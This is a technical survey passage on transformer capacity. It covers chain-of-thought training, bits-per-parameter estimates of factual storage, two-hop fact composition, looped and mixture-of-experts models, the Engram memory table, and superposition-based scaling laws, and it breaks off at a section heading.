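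For parity, a single pass is enough in principle, and written steps mainly make the solution easier to find. But a single pass of fixed depth probably can't track the cups, so training can't remove the need for steps in that task. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model's written steps are replaced with filler, its accuracy falls to the best that a circuit of fixed depth can achieve, however the model was trained. For the cups, that is chance if TC⁰ differs from NC¹. As predicted, small transformers trained with written steps solved the cup task at every length tested and fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps.

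Abbe and colleagues extended their proof for the three-ring task to show that transformers still fail when they have space for intermediate steps but get no guidance on how to use it. Training on suitable intermediate steps breaks the task into parts with low globality, and the format of the steps affects how well the trained model generalises. When each step built only on the previous state, transformers trained on the parity of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits.

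A network can also learn a computation by writing out the steps, then learn to do it without writing them. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues study a curriculum that first trains a model on complete written steps and then removes them a few at a time. For parity on an unknown subset of the bits, they prove that a simplified one-layer transformer learns the written procedure and eventually computes the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* proves a similar result for a transformer with log₂ k layers, where k is the number of relevant bits. Training on the answers alone would not have found such a network efficiently.

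Ordering the examples from easy to hard can have the same effect. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies a chain of k lookups, each with N possible results. Learning this from final answers alone takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with k, for a broad class of learning methods that includes standard gradient training. A polynomial number is enough if the model first learns single lookups, then chains of two, four, eight and so on. Each new layer in the solution also doubles the length of the chain, as in the method for following pointers.

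These results make it difficult to infer from an architecture alone what a model will learn. Two identical networks may end up with different abilities because only one was trained on the intermediate steps. The theorems about failure mostly concern networks that start from random weights and are trained only on final answers. Language models are trained on text that contains many worked solutions and easy examples, which may help them learn some of what those networks fail to learn, but nobody has measured how much it helps.

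Removing the written steps can also make a network generalise worse. Tsilivis and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to keep a running total that wraps around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock, for up to 25 steps. As the networks wrote fewer steps, they became less accurate on inputs drawn from a different distribution. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that work on the training distribution but generalise worse than the written procedure. With the same number of parameters, wide networks learned to do without the written steps more reliably than deep ones, which suggests that the networks weren't simply moving each written step into its own layer.

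## How many facts fit in the weights, and what does it cost to combine them?

The weights store a fact such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as a small function that turns the features for the subject and the relation into a feature for the answer. This function is like the AND of two features, except that no general rule gives the answer, so training has to store each fact separately. This makes facts easier to count than other computations, and researchers have measured how many of them trained models hold.

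### Counting facts in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender at random, then wrote these details as English sentences. Because every value comes from a known list, we can calculate exactly how much information the biographies contain. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes 16 bits to specify, and a university is one of 300, which takes about 8. Each person's details total 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

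A model's loss on these details, expressed in bits, is the amount of information it still lacks. It is 47.6 bits per person for a model that guesses evenly and zero for one that knows everything. Allen-Zhu and Li add up what the model has learned about names and details and divide by the number of parameters:

bits per parameter = N × [(log₂ N₀ − loss on the name) + (47.6 − loss on the details)] / P

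Here N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million) and P is the number of parameters. Even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next, so its loss on the name is log₂ N. With 100,000 people, it can learn 10.6 bits about each person's name and 47.6 bits about their other details, or 5.8 million bits in total. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a model needs about as many bits in its weights as the formula gives to reach a given loss on random data of this kind.

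The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters and were trained until each fact had come up 1,000 times, usually in different wording. Peak storage was always at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3, whatever its depth or width. At 2 bits per parameter, the 100,000 biographies would need a model with 2.9 million parameters. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use the stored facts to answer questions about the other half, with a modest loss of accuracy in models that were close to full.

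The figure of 2 bits depends on several conditions.

| Condition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 1,000 exposures, no feed-forward sublayers | About 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, weights rounded to 8 bits after training | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, weights rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 |
| 1,000 exposures, 32 experts per layer | About 1.3 times lower |
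| 100 exposures, with seven-eighths of the text about other people the model rarely sees | Up to 20 times lower than without that text |

The row on experts refers to mixture-of-experts models, which have many small feed-forward networks in each layer and use only one or two per token. The models in this test used 8.8% of their parameters at a time but stored facts in nearly all of them. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar pattern in real mixture-of-experts models, whose factual knowledge depended more on their total parameter count than on the number of parameters used per token.

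At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Web text is less favourable than their biographies because many facts appear in it only a few times, surrounded by material that isn't worth learning. Putting a special token before every useful biography reduced the twentyfold loss of capacity in the last row of the table to a twofold loss.

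### Why other estimates differ

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. For each model, they measured how many bits it saved in describing the training data, and took the highest value across data sets of different sizes. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only 9%.

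Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the lower figure from losses and rounded weights only in a separate test, although Morris and colleagues write that it came from an estimate based on rounding the weights. A more likely reason for the difference is that the random-sequence method counts every token, whereas the biography formula counts only names and details and omits anything else the model memorises about the text.

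Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, applied both measurements to the same biography models. With 16-bit weights, the method based on Morris and colleagues' gave results 1.55 to 2.13 times higher. The ratio of 3.6 to 2 is 1.8, which falls within that range, so the choice of method could account for the whole gap. Both methods should exclude general knowledge of grammar and sentence templates, so Paudel and Sheshappanavar infer that the extra bits are information about individual people beyond the scored details, though they haven't identified that information.

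Training time may also matter. A model with 6.9 million parameters is full after about 36,000 random sequences, and Morris and colleagues trained long enough to show it each of these about 57,000 times. However, Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that more than 1,000 exposures would add much.

Two other estimates from 2026 are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for a family of small transformers that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. Each figure is the most the researchers observed, so the true capacity may be higher.

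The biography formula can also give a misleading result when a model is confidently wrong. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models whose main weights could take only three values, and in many runs the measured capacity rose and then collapsed. In one model with 25 million parameters, it fell from 0.34 to 0.10 bits per parameter, even though the model predicted names, cities and birth years about as well as before. The model had never learned birth months and had begun to make very confident wrong guesses, which raised its loss on them from about 4 bits to about 23. In the formula, this cancelled out what the model had learned about the other details. The method based on Morris and colleagues' showed no collapse at this size.

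Low precision reduces how much knowledge models store, even without a collapse. With a better training schedule, models of this size stored about 0.4 bits per parameter with three-valued weights and 1.2 with 4-bit weights, compared with 1.7 at 16 bits. The 4-bit result supports Allen-Zhu and Li's conjecture that models keep more knowledge at this precision if they train with it from the start.

### A matrix that stores facts

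Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, explain how a network could store facts this densely. In their simplest construction, every input has a direction e and every answer has a direction u, both of length 1. To store one fact, we multiply each number in u by each number in e, which gives a d × d matrix written ueᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by e returns u, and multiplying it by any direction perpendicular to e returns zero. To store many facts, we add up their matrices:

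W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

A small example fits three facts into a 2 × 2 matrix. Suppose the inputs "France", "Japan" and "Kenya" have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and so do the answers "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Nairobi". Each pair of inputs then has an overlap of −1/2, so multiplying W by the direction for "France" gives

Paris − ½ Tokyo − ½ Nairobi

where each name stands for that answer's direction. To choose an answer, the model compares this vector with all three. The score for Paris is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, and the scores for Tokyo and Nairobi are −½ − ½ + ¼ = −0.75. The right answer wins, and by symmetry the other two countries work equally well. With perpendicular directions, the plane would have room for only two inputs.

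In larger matrices, interference grows slowly as facts are added. If N facts have random directions and each has its own answer, the right answer scores about 1, while a wrong answer's score is the sum of about N small errors. Each error is the product of two overlaps of about 1/√d, where d is the width, so their sum is roughly √N/d. For a width of 4,096 and 100,000 facts, this is about 0.08, and the highest of the 100,000 wrong scores is typically around 0.35. With a million facts, the highest wrong score is about 1.2, so the model usually gives a wrong answer.

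Nichani and colleagues prove that the matrix can store a number of facts close to its number of parameters, d², apart from logarithmic factors. By a rough calculation, every answer is likely to be right for N up to about d²/(8 ln N), or 170,000 facts in 16.8 million parameters. Each fact then takes about 100 parameters and carries 17 bits, because it picks one answer out of 170,000. As N grows, the parameters and bits per fact increase in proportion, so the matrix stores 0.18 bits per parameter at any width. Trained transformers store about ten times as many bits per parameter as this simple sum does.

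The matrix is much less accurate when many facts share an answer. If 100,000 people were born in 200 cities, each city's direction appears in 500 of the stored facts, and the errors from those facts add up along that direction to about √(500/4,096), or 0.35. The highest of the 199 wrong scores is then close to 1, and the matrix gets the city right for only about half of the people.

A feed-forward sublayer can reduce this interference because its neurons are nonlinear. In Nichani and colleagues' construction, the neurons together raise each overlap to a power. Squaring, for example, reduces an overlap of 0.016 to 0.00024 but leaves an input's overlap with itself at 1. The sublayer needs enough neurons to approximate the power, and the number of parameters again has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

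They also build a complete one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and then give the answer. It can store the facts either in its attention matrices or in its feed-forward sublayer. In experiments, the number of facts such transformers learned grew linearly with their total parameter count, and extra attention parameters could make up for missing feed-forward ones. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise found that models without feed-forward sublayers can store as much as ordinary ones. No other design can make the number of facts grow much faster with the number of parameters, because N random facts with M possible answers always take N log₂ M bits.

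### Two facts in one pass

To answer "Who employs Anna's sister?", a model has to find the sister, say Beth, and then look up Beth's employer in a later layer. This may require it to store the same fact in several places.

In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested this by measuring how much of a model's capacity such questions take up. They invented populations of 1,000 to 250,000 people. Each person had 17 randomly chosen relations to other people, such as a mother or a boss, and four other properties, such as an employer. They then trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters and usually four layers, on questions about single facts and questions that combined two facts. The training data had ten two-step questions for every one-step question, and training continued until the loss had almost stopped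 falling.

A model could answer the two-step questions in three ways, which take different amounts of storage. The next table gives these amounts for 10,000 people, counting only the 17 relations. Each relation takes 13.3 bits because its answer is one of 10,000 people.

| What the model stores | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each | New two-step questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each fact, used for both steps | 2.3 million | 1.1 million | Any that combine two known facts |
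| Two copies of each fact, one for each step | 4.5 million | 2.3 million | Those whose facts have both appeared at the same step in training |
| A separate answer to every two-step question | 38 million | 19 million | None |

Johnston and colleagues converted each model's loss into bits under each of these assumptions and plotted the result against model size. For models that answered directly, the assumption of two copies per fact fitted best. The smallest models did little better than guessing. As models got larger, the estimate rose almost to the line for 2 bits per parameter, then levelled off because there was little left to learn. Models that wrote down the intermediate person learned more than they could have if they had stored each fact twice, and came close to the limit for one copy.

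This evidence depends on the capacity being 2 bits per parameter. In the same study, models trained only on single facts with matching settings reached about 1.6. If that is the true limit, the two-step models seem to have stored more than they had room for, perhaps because the two copies share some of their information. The calculation also relies on rough approximations, and the results for 12-layer models were less consistent.

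A separate test of generalisation supports the same conclusion. The researchers left certain facts out of the two-step questions but kept them in the one-step questions, so the models still learned them. Without written steps, no model could use one of these facts in a step of a two-step question if the fact had been left out of that step during training. The models could answer new two-step questions if both facts had appeared in the same steps of other questions.

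Linear probes didn't reveal any of this. They recovered the intermediate person no better from models that combined facts than from models that memorised answers. The memorising models came from an experiment with four relations instead of 17. These small models filled their capacity with separate answers to two-step questions and never properly learned the single facts. They had enough capacity to do much better by combining facts, but switching would have meant losing answers they had already memorised.

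If every fact needed two copies, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 7 billion bits of facts instead of 14 billion. Longer chains could need more copies, but only of facts that the model uses at several positions. Real models may also avoid some of this duplication by learning a combined relation such as "maternal grandmother" directly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) says it is unclear whether language models split questions about such relations into steps or encode the combined relation.

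### When models learn to combine facts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on two-step questions that used only some of them. As in the earlier study by Johnston and colleagues, the model never learned to use an unpractised fact for the second lookup. Late in training, however, it began to use unpractised facts for the first lookup, which did not happen in the earlier study. The difference may come from spare capacity, since many of the earlier models were nearly full, but neither paper tests this.

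Zhang and colleagues traced the asymmetry to the layers. By the fifth layer, their model had usually worked out the intermediate entity, the equivalent of Beth. They replaced that entity's vector with one for the same entity taken from a different fact, such as "Carl's neighbour is Beth". Early in training, this usually led to a wrong answer, but later the model usually still answered correctly. It had learned to represent an entity the same way regardless of how the question led to it, so the second lookup could use the result of a first lookup that the model had practised only as a single fact.

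The upper layers had a different problem, because they had never learned to look up the facts themselves. When a question required only one fact, the lower layers had already found the answer, and the upper layers only had to convert it into an output token. When the researchers trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words, the model did much better on the questions it had failed. This extra training contained no two-step questions, so the model had failed because its upper layers lacked access to the facts.

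Storage can't be the only obstacle, because models also have trouble when the prompt supplies both facts. Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, gave models three people's birth years and three statements of the form "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. Base transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens and given no later training, were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years. Most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. As mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve such problems perfectly when the prompt repeated the facts.

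Running the same layers twice removes the need for a second copy of the facts, but it doesn't always let a model combine them reliably. The looped model in *DiscoLoop* (2026) could recall every fact in one run through its layers but still combined facts imperfectly. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, attribute such failures partly to the form in which the intermediate entity reaches the second lookup. An internal vector for "Beth" may differ from the embedding of the word "Beth", which is what the layers receive when they learn single facts.

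Zhang and Chen designed three looped models that convert the intermediate result back into a word embedding, and tested them on questions whose intermediate entity had never played that role in training. An ordinary eight-layer transformer answered at most 1.2% of these questions, while two of the three looped models answered nearly all of them. But these models were trained only on the answers, as in most controlled studies, whereas language models learn to predict every token. When the designs were trained to predict every token, the more successful one's accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then declined. It could still recall both facts, but it increasingly failed at the second lookup.

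## What happens when storage and processing are changed separately?

Larger transformers usually have more layers, wider vectors and more parameters, so comparing a small model with a large one can't show which of these caused an improvement. Some designs change computation and parameter count separately. Looped models run the same layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters. Mixture-of-experts models have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token. Other models add a table of stored vectors that takes almost no computation to use. None of these designs widens the residual stream, so the storage they vary is in the weights, and the room for features in the activations stays the same.

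### Running the same layers again

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models that pass each token's vector through the same stack of layers more than once. A model with 24 layers and four loops does as much computation as a 96-layer model but has only 24 layers of weights.

Their storage test used invented biographies like those Allen-Zhu and Li used, with 20,000 to 500,000 people and 1,000 exposures to each person. The models had 1 to 40 million parameters and ran their layers either once or four times. They stored about 2 bits per parameter in both cases, so quadrupling the computation didn't let them store more facts. As *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) points out, this result covers only the output after the final loop.

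The processing test required very few facts. The model had to work out nested expressions such as (a × b) + (c − d) modulo 23, meaning the remainder after division by 23, without writing any steps. It needed the rules for adding, subtracting and multiplying the numbers from 0 to 22, and had to apply them in the right order. The next table gives the accuracy on the longest expressions at three levels of difficulty. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

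| Layers stored | Times run | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 1 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Every looped model beat the model that had the same number of parameters but ran its layers only once. A model that ran three layers four times also beat one with 12 separate layers, scoring 92.2% against 34.8% on the hardest problems, even though the 12-layer model did the same amount of computation and had four times as many weights in its layers.

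The 12-layer model had room for the solution, since it could have copied the weights of the three looped layers four times, but training didn't find it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights gives training a much smaller set of functions to search, which helps if the task repeats the same procedure. Their figures are the best of three runs, so they show what each design can achieve but not how reliably it does so.

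In a second test, which required combining facts, Zhu and colleagues invented 500 people and 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor", and asked questions that follow three relations in a row. Of the 800,000 possible questions, a six-layer model needed fewer in training when it ran its layers two or four times. With four passes, it also did better than a model with 24 separate layers, which does the same amount of computation. They caution, however, that the 24-layer model may have done badly by chance or for lack of tuning.

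Loops could help here by removing the need for a second copy of each fact. Zhu and colleagues prove in a simplified case that a looped model can reuse what it has stored. A single looped layer stores some of a graph's connections in its weights and reads the others from the prompt. It can use the stored connections in every loop. The length of the paths it is guaranteed to find doubles with each loop after the first. The construction requires vectors with twice as many dimensions as the graph has points, and every token must be able to attend to every other.

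Other theoretical results also add more than loops. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) discusses a proof that a looped transformer can reproduce m written reasoning steps in m loops. That construction also uses m extra token positions, wider vectors and more attention heads, so the result can't be attributed to the loops alone. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) cites control experiments in which the benefit depended on where a model used its extra computation, not just on repeating layers.

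### Loops in larger models

Zhu and colleagues also trained two larger models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run their layers four times. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, the smaller Ouro scored 82.4%, while Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 59.6%. The two tied at 71% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the smaller Ouro scored 67.4% and Qwen3 scored 73.2%.

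This pattern fits the idea that loops help reasoning more than knowledge, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loops. The models were trained on different data, and Ouro's later training included a lot of mathematics, code and worked answers. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters also take more computation than one pass through 4 billion.

Ouro makes a prediction after every loop, so Zhu and colleagues could compare the first loop with the fourth. Accuracy rose from 31% to 79% on elementary mathematics and from 24% to 58% on formal logic. It rose only from 44% to 50% on virology and from 36% to 39% on a category called global facts. They take this as evidence that loops help models use knowledge without adding any. But accuracy also rose from 44% to 82% on high-school geography, and only from 27% to 36% on abstract algebra.

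The first loop is also a poor substitute for a model without loops. During training, a learned gate sets how much each loop's error counts. In one four-loop model, the gate gave the first loop an average weight of 0.04%, so that loop was trained very little to produce correct answers by itself.

Users also cannot keep improving a trained model by running more loops. The smaller Ouro model's MMLU score fell by about three points between four loops and eight. A version of the larger model that writes out its reasoning scored 70% on a 2024 mathematics competition with three loops, but only 39% with eight.

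A fairer comparison gives the ordinary model as many separate layers as the looped model runs, counting each repeat. Zhu and colleagues made this comparison with smaller models, of up to about 1.4 billion parameters, and the models with separate layers scored higher on average across six benchmarks. At the largest size, the advantage was 1.7 percentage points over a model with two loops and 2.5 points over one with four.

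Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this cost more precisely. They trained 116 models in which every token passed through 20 layers. In the looped models, the first two and last two layers ran once, and a shared block in the middle ran r times. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the error on new text from the amount of training data and an effective number of parameters:

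effective parameters = parameters used once + r^φ × parameters in the loop

φ is 1 if running a block again helps as much as adding a new block, and 0 if it doesn't help at all. The fitted value was 0.46, so running a block four times is equivalent to having about 1.9 separate blocks. A model with 410 million parameters looped this way predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. When Schwethelm and colleagues gave all designs the same training compute, the looped models did worse, and the gap grew with the number of loops.

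The exchange rate, φ, depends on the design. Carrying two parallel residual streams between loops raised φ to 0.65. A common shortcut, which adjusts the weights using only the later loops, lowered it to 0.38. The shortcut still reduced the error for the same total compute, because it left more compute for training on more text.

Two of these results complicate the division between knowledge and reasoning. First, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on maths word problems or simple reasoning tasks, though they suggest that more reasoning in the training data might reveal one. Second, φ for knowledge questions was above 0.46, but it should be close to 0 if recall depended only on the number of stored parameters. A likely reason is that these models weren't full. The biography test measures the most a model can store, whereas a model trained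 on ordinary text may fail to learn or retrieve a fact long before it runs out of room.

*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) gives preliminary evidence for the original division between storage and processing. Loops improved performance on mathematics but helped little on commonsense questions, and adding banks of stored vectors narrowed the gap on those questions.

### More parameters with the same computation

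A mixture-of-experts layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters but barely changes the number of active parameters, which are those that process a given token.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, tested what the inactive parameters contribute. In one experiment, models memorised phone books of up to 3 million made-up names and numbers. The size of the largest phone book a model could recite with at least 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, and its active parameters made little difference. One model with 42 million active parameters beat an ordinary model with ten times as many.

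In another experiment, models had to find the shortest path between two points in new graphs with 50 points. Accuracy rose with the number of active parameters, but adding more experts helped little.

The researchers explain both results with theorems about one-layer transformers. To memorise arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random inputs, the router can spread the inputs over K experts, so each expert has to learn only about n/K labels. Scoring the experts takes about another K × d parameters, where d is the width. For a million inputs, a width of 100 and 100 experts, this gives roughly 20,000 active parameters, compared with about a million for an ordinary model. (These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.)

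Routing doesn't help in the same way when the network has to decide whether two given points in a graph have a neighbour in common. The information about both points' neighbours has to pass through the attention output before it reaches the experts, and no expert can restore what is missing from that output. For a fixed number of heads, the width must therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of points, however many experts there are. The same limit applies to an ordinary model of the same width, which has an advantage only when it uses the same total number of parameters as the model with experts, because its vectors can then be wider.

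Jelassi and colleagues then trained models on about 65 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics. On questions about the world, mixture-of-experts models roughly matched ordinary models with the same total number of parameters, despite using far fewer of them per token. They did worse on commonsense and mathematics questions. However, the ordinary models were also wider, with larger attention sublayers and residual streams, so we can't tell from this experiment whether reasoning benefits from more active parameters or from more width.

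*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) separated some of these factors by varying the width, the number of experts from 8 to 256, and the number of experts per token from 2 to 16. All the models trained on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts steadily improved trivia scores, but grade-school maths scores rose and then fell, even though the models kept getting better at predicting text. Code generation scores declined similarly when the researchers repeated the experiment with more code in the training data. Neither reinforcement learning on maths problems nor taking the most common of 128 answers removed the drop in maths scores.

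A shortage of data may be part of the explanation, because with a fixed amount of text, each added expert leaves fewer training tokens per parameter. Maths accuracy was highest at around 20 tokens per parameter, counting all the experts, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Nakamura and colleagues therefore expect that more training text could make larger numbers of experts useful for reasoning too. Computation also mattered, because at the same number of tokens per parameter, models that used more experts per token did better at maths.

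The labels "memorisation" and "reasoning" are uncertain. Both papers used HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Jelassi and colleagues counted it as a reasoning task, while Nakamura and colleagues counted it as a memorisation task.

### Looking up stored vectors

A memory layer is closer to pure storage than an expert, which still does a lot of computation when the model uses it. The layer holds a large table of keys and values, finds the few keys that match a token's current vector, and adds the corresponding values to the residual stream. Each token uses only a small part of the table, so the table can grow with little effect on computation.

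Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, went further with a design called Engram, developed at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Engram finds its entries from the text alone, in four steps:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, after removing differences such as capital letters.
2. A fixed formula, called a hash function, converts each of these short phrases into positions in the table. Different phrases can land on the same position, so Engram uses several hash functions for each phrase and joins the vectors it finds.
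3. A gate compares the result with the token's current vector, which already contains information from the rest of the text. If the two don't fit, the gate reduces the stored vector to almost nothing.
4. The model adds what remains to the residual stream.

The positions depend only on the tokens, so the computer can fetch the entries before the model reaches that layer. In one test, Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in the computer's main memory rather than on the graphics chip, which slowed text generation by at most 2.8%.

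One experiment compared this kind of storage with experts by holding total and active parameters fixed and dividing the inactive parameters between experts and the table. In models with about 10 billion parameters, the prediction error was 1.7248 with experts alone and fell to 1.7109 when the table received about 20% of the inactive parameters. Giving the table around 60% produced about the same error as using only experts, and larger shares made the model worse. The best split was similar in models about half the size, with 20–25% going to the table.

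The curve has a minimum because neither kind of storage can fully replace the other. Without a table, the model has to use its layers to rebuild common phrases. If it has too few experts, it loses computation that can depend on the wider context, and a table indexed by only three tokens can't replace that computation.

Cheng and colleagues then trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens. Each had 26.7 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion of them per token. One had 72 experts per layer that the router could choose from, and the other had 55 such experts per layer and a table of 5.7 billion parameters.

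| Test | Experts only | Experts and table | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual recall) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 2.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

The memory table improved scores on the reasoning tests more than on the two tests of factual recall, even though such a table should mainly help with facts. Cheng and colleagues propose that the table frees the early layers for other work. They cite an earlier experiment in which a language model took about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales". The first layers represented only Wales, the next ones represented a princess of Wales, and the sixth represented the particular person. A model that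 can look up "Princess of Wales" needs fewer layers to assemble the name.

Their measurements support this. When they applied the output matrix to intermediate vectors, the predictions approached their final form earlier in the models with a table. Vectors from layer 5 of the model with 5.7 billion table parameters most resembled those from about layer 12 of the model without a table. A single table worked best early in the model, after one layer of attention. If models mainly combine information in the first half of their layers, as Csordás and colleagues found, saving a few early layers could be especially valuable.

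But similar vectors don't prove that the freed layers perform extra reasoning steps, and the table may also free attention from tracking nearby words. After training on long texts, a model with a table found several requested items in a long text 97.0% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a model without one. It scored 87.2% on following chains of variable assignments, compared with 77.0% for the other model. The comparison used an earlier version of the table model that predicted text only as well as the other model, so better general ability is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

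They also switched the table off in a trained model. The model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension, where the text contains the answer. It therefore relied on the table for facts. The experiment is less informative about reasoning, because removing the table gives later layers vectors unlike any they received in training.

### How separable are they?

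Storage of arbitrary facts comes closest to being independent of computation. It stayed at about 2 bits per parameter when looping through the same layers quadrupled the computation, and it scaled with total parameters even when routing left most of them inactive for any given token. A designer can therefore add storage for facts with very little extra computation per token, or add computation without increasing storage.

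The effects of storage and processing on what a model can do are harder to separate. Engram improved reasoning without increasing computation per token, which suggests that ordinary transformers use the same layers to retrieve knowledge and to work with it, and that extra storage can leave more layers for processing. The extra computation in a loop can likewise reduce the need for duplicate storage.

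None of these comparisons changes only one thing. A looped model uses more computation than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, and has fewer parameters than an ordinary model that uses the same computation. Adding experts to a fixed training run reduces the data per parameter, and replacing experts with active parameters often changes the width. Differences in training can also look like differences in capacity, as when 12 separate layers failed to learn a procedure that three repeated layers had learned. The evidence still supports separate limits on storing and processing facts, but it doesn't support assigning each benchmark to one of them.

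## Does the room for features predict what a model can do?

Larger transformers are better at predicting text. Their average error, the loss, consists of a constant and a part that shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the model doubles in size. Researchers call this decline a scaling law. If the room for features causes the decline, a model's width should predict its loss. How well width would then predict ability depends on how closely ability follows loss.

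### A toy model in which width sets the loss

The best evidence for a link between width and loss comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). The paper adapts the toy network that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. This network compresses m features into a vector of width d and reconstructs them with ReLUs. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and when active it takes a random value between 0 and 2. Some features are much more common than others, just as some words are in text.

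Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition by changing the training rule. One version shrank every feature's vector a little at each step, so the rarer features disappeared. The other pulled every vector towards length 1, so the model kept all the features.

In the first case, which they call weak superposition, the network ideally stores the d most common features and drops the rest. Its loss is then

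4/3 × the sum of pᵢ over the dropped features

where 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. How quickly this falls depends on the data. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1 and a very long list of features, the loss falls as 1/d^(α − 1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width removes only about 13% of it.

Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between features. Directions spread evenly over d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so their squared overlap averages 1/d. Since the loss is a squared error, it should be proportional to 1/d, and doubling the width d should halve it.

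The experiments matched this. With 10,240 features and widths d from 8 to 1,024, Liu and colleagues fitted the loss to 1/d raised to some power. The power was 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. Having more features active at once raised the loss but didn't change the power.

The rule changes if a few features are far more common than the rest. Only about d²/2 directions can all keep their overlaps near the minimum, so any further features must overlap more. When α is above about 1.5, the loss from these further features matters most, and the total loss falls roughly as 1/d^(2(α − 1)).

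The geometric explanation is also incomplete. At a width of 512, one active feature would leak into the 10,239 other outputs, and the squared errors would add up to about 20 times the squared signal. The ReLUs and biases must therefore remove most of the interference. Liu and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect how the loss scales, but they didn't solve the model exactly.

Even in this toy model, loss depends on the network's width rather than on how many features fit. Under strong superposition, a wider network stores the same features as a narrower one, but with less interference. Doubling the width only halves the loss, whereas the number of almost perpendicular directions available for features grows exponentially with width.

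### The test on language models

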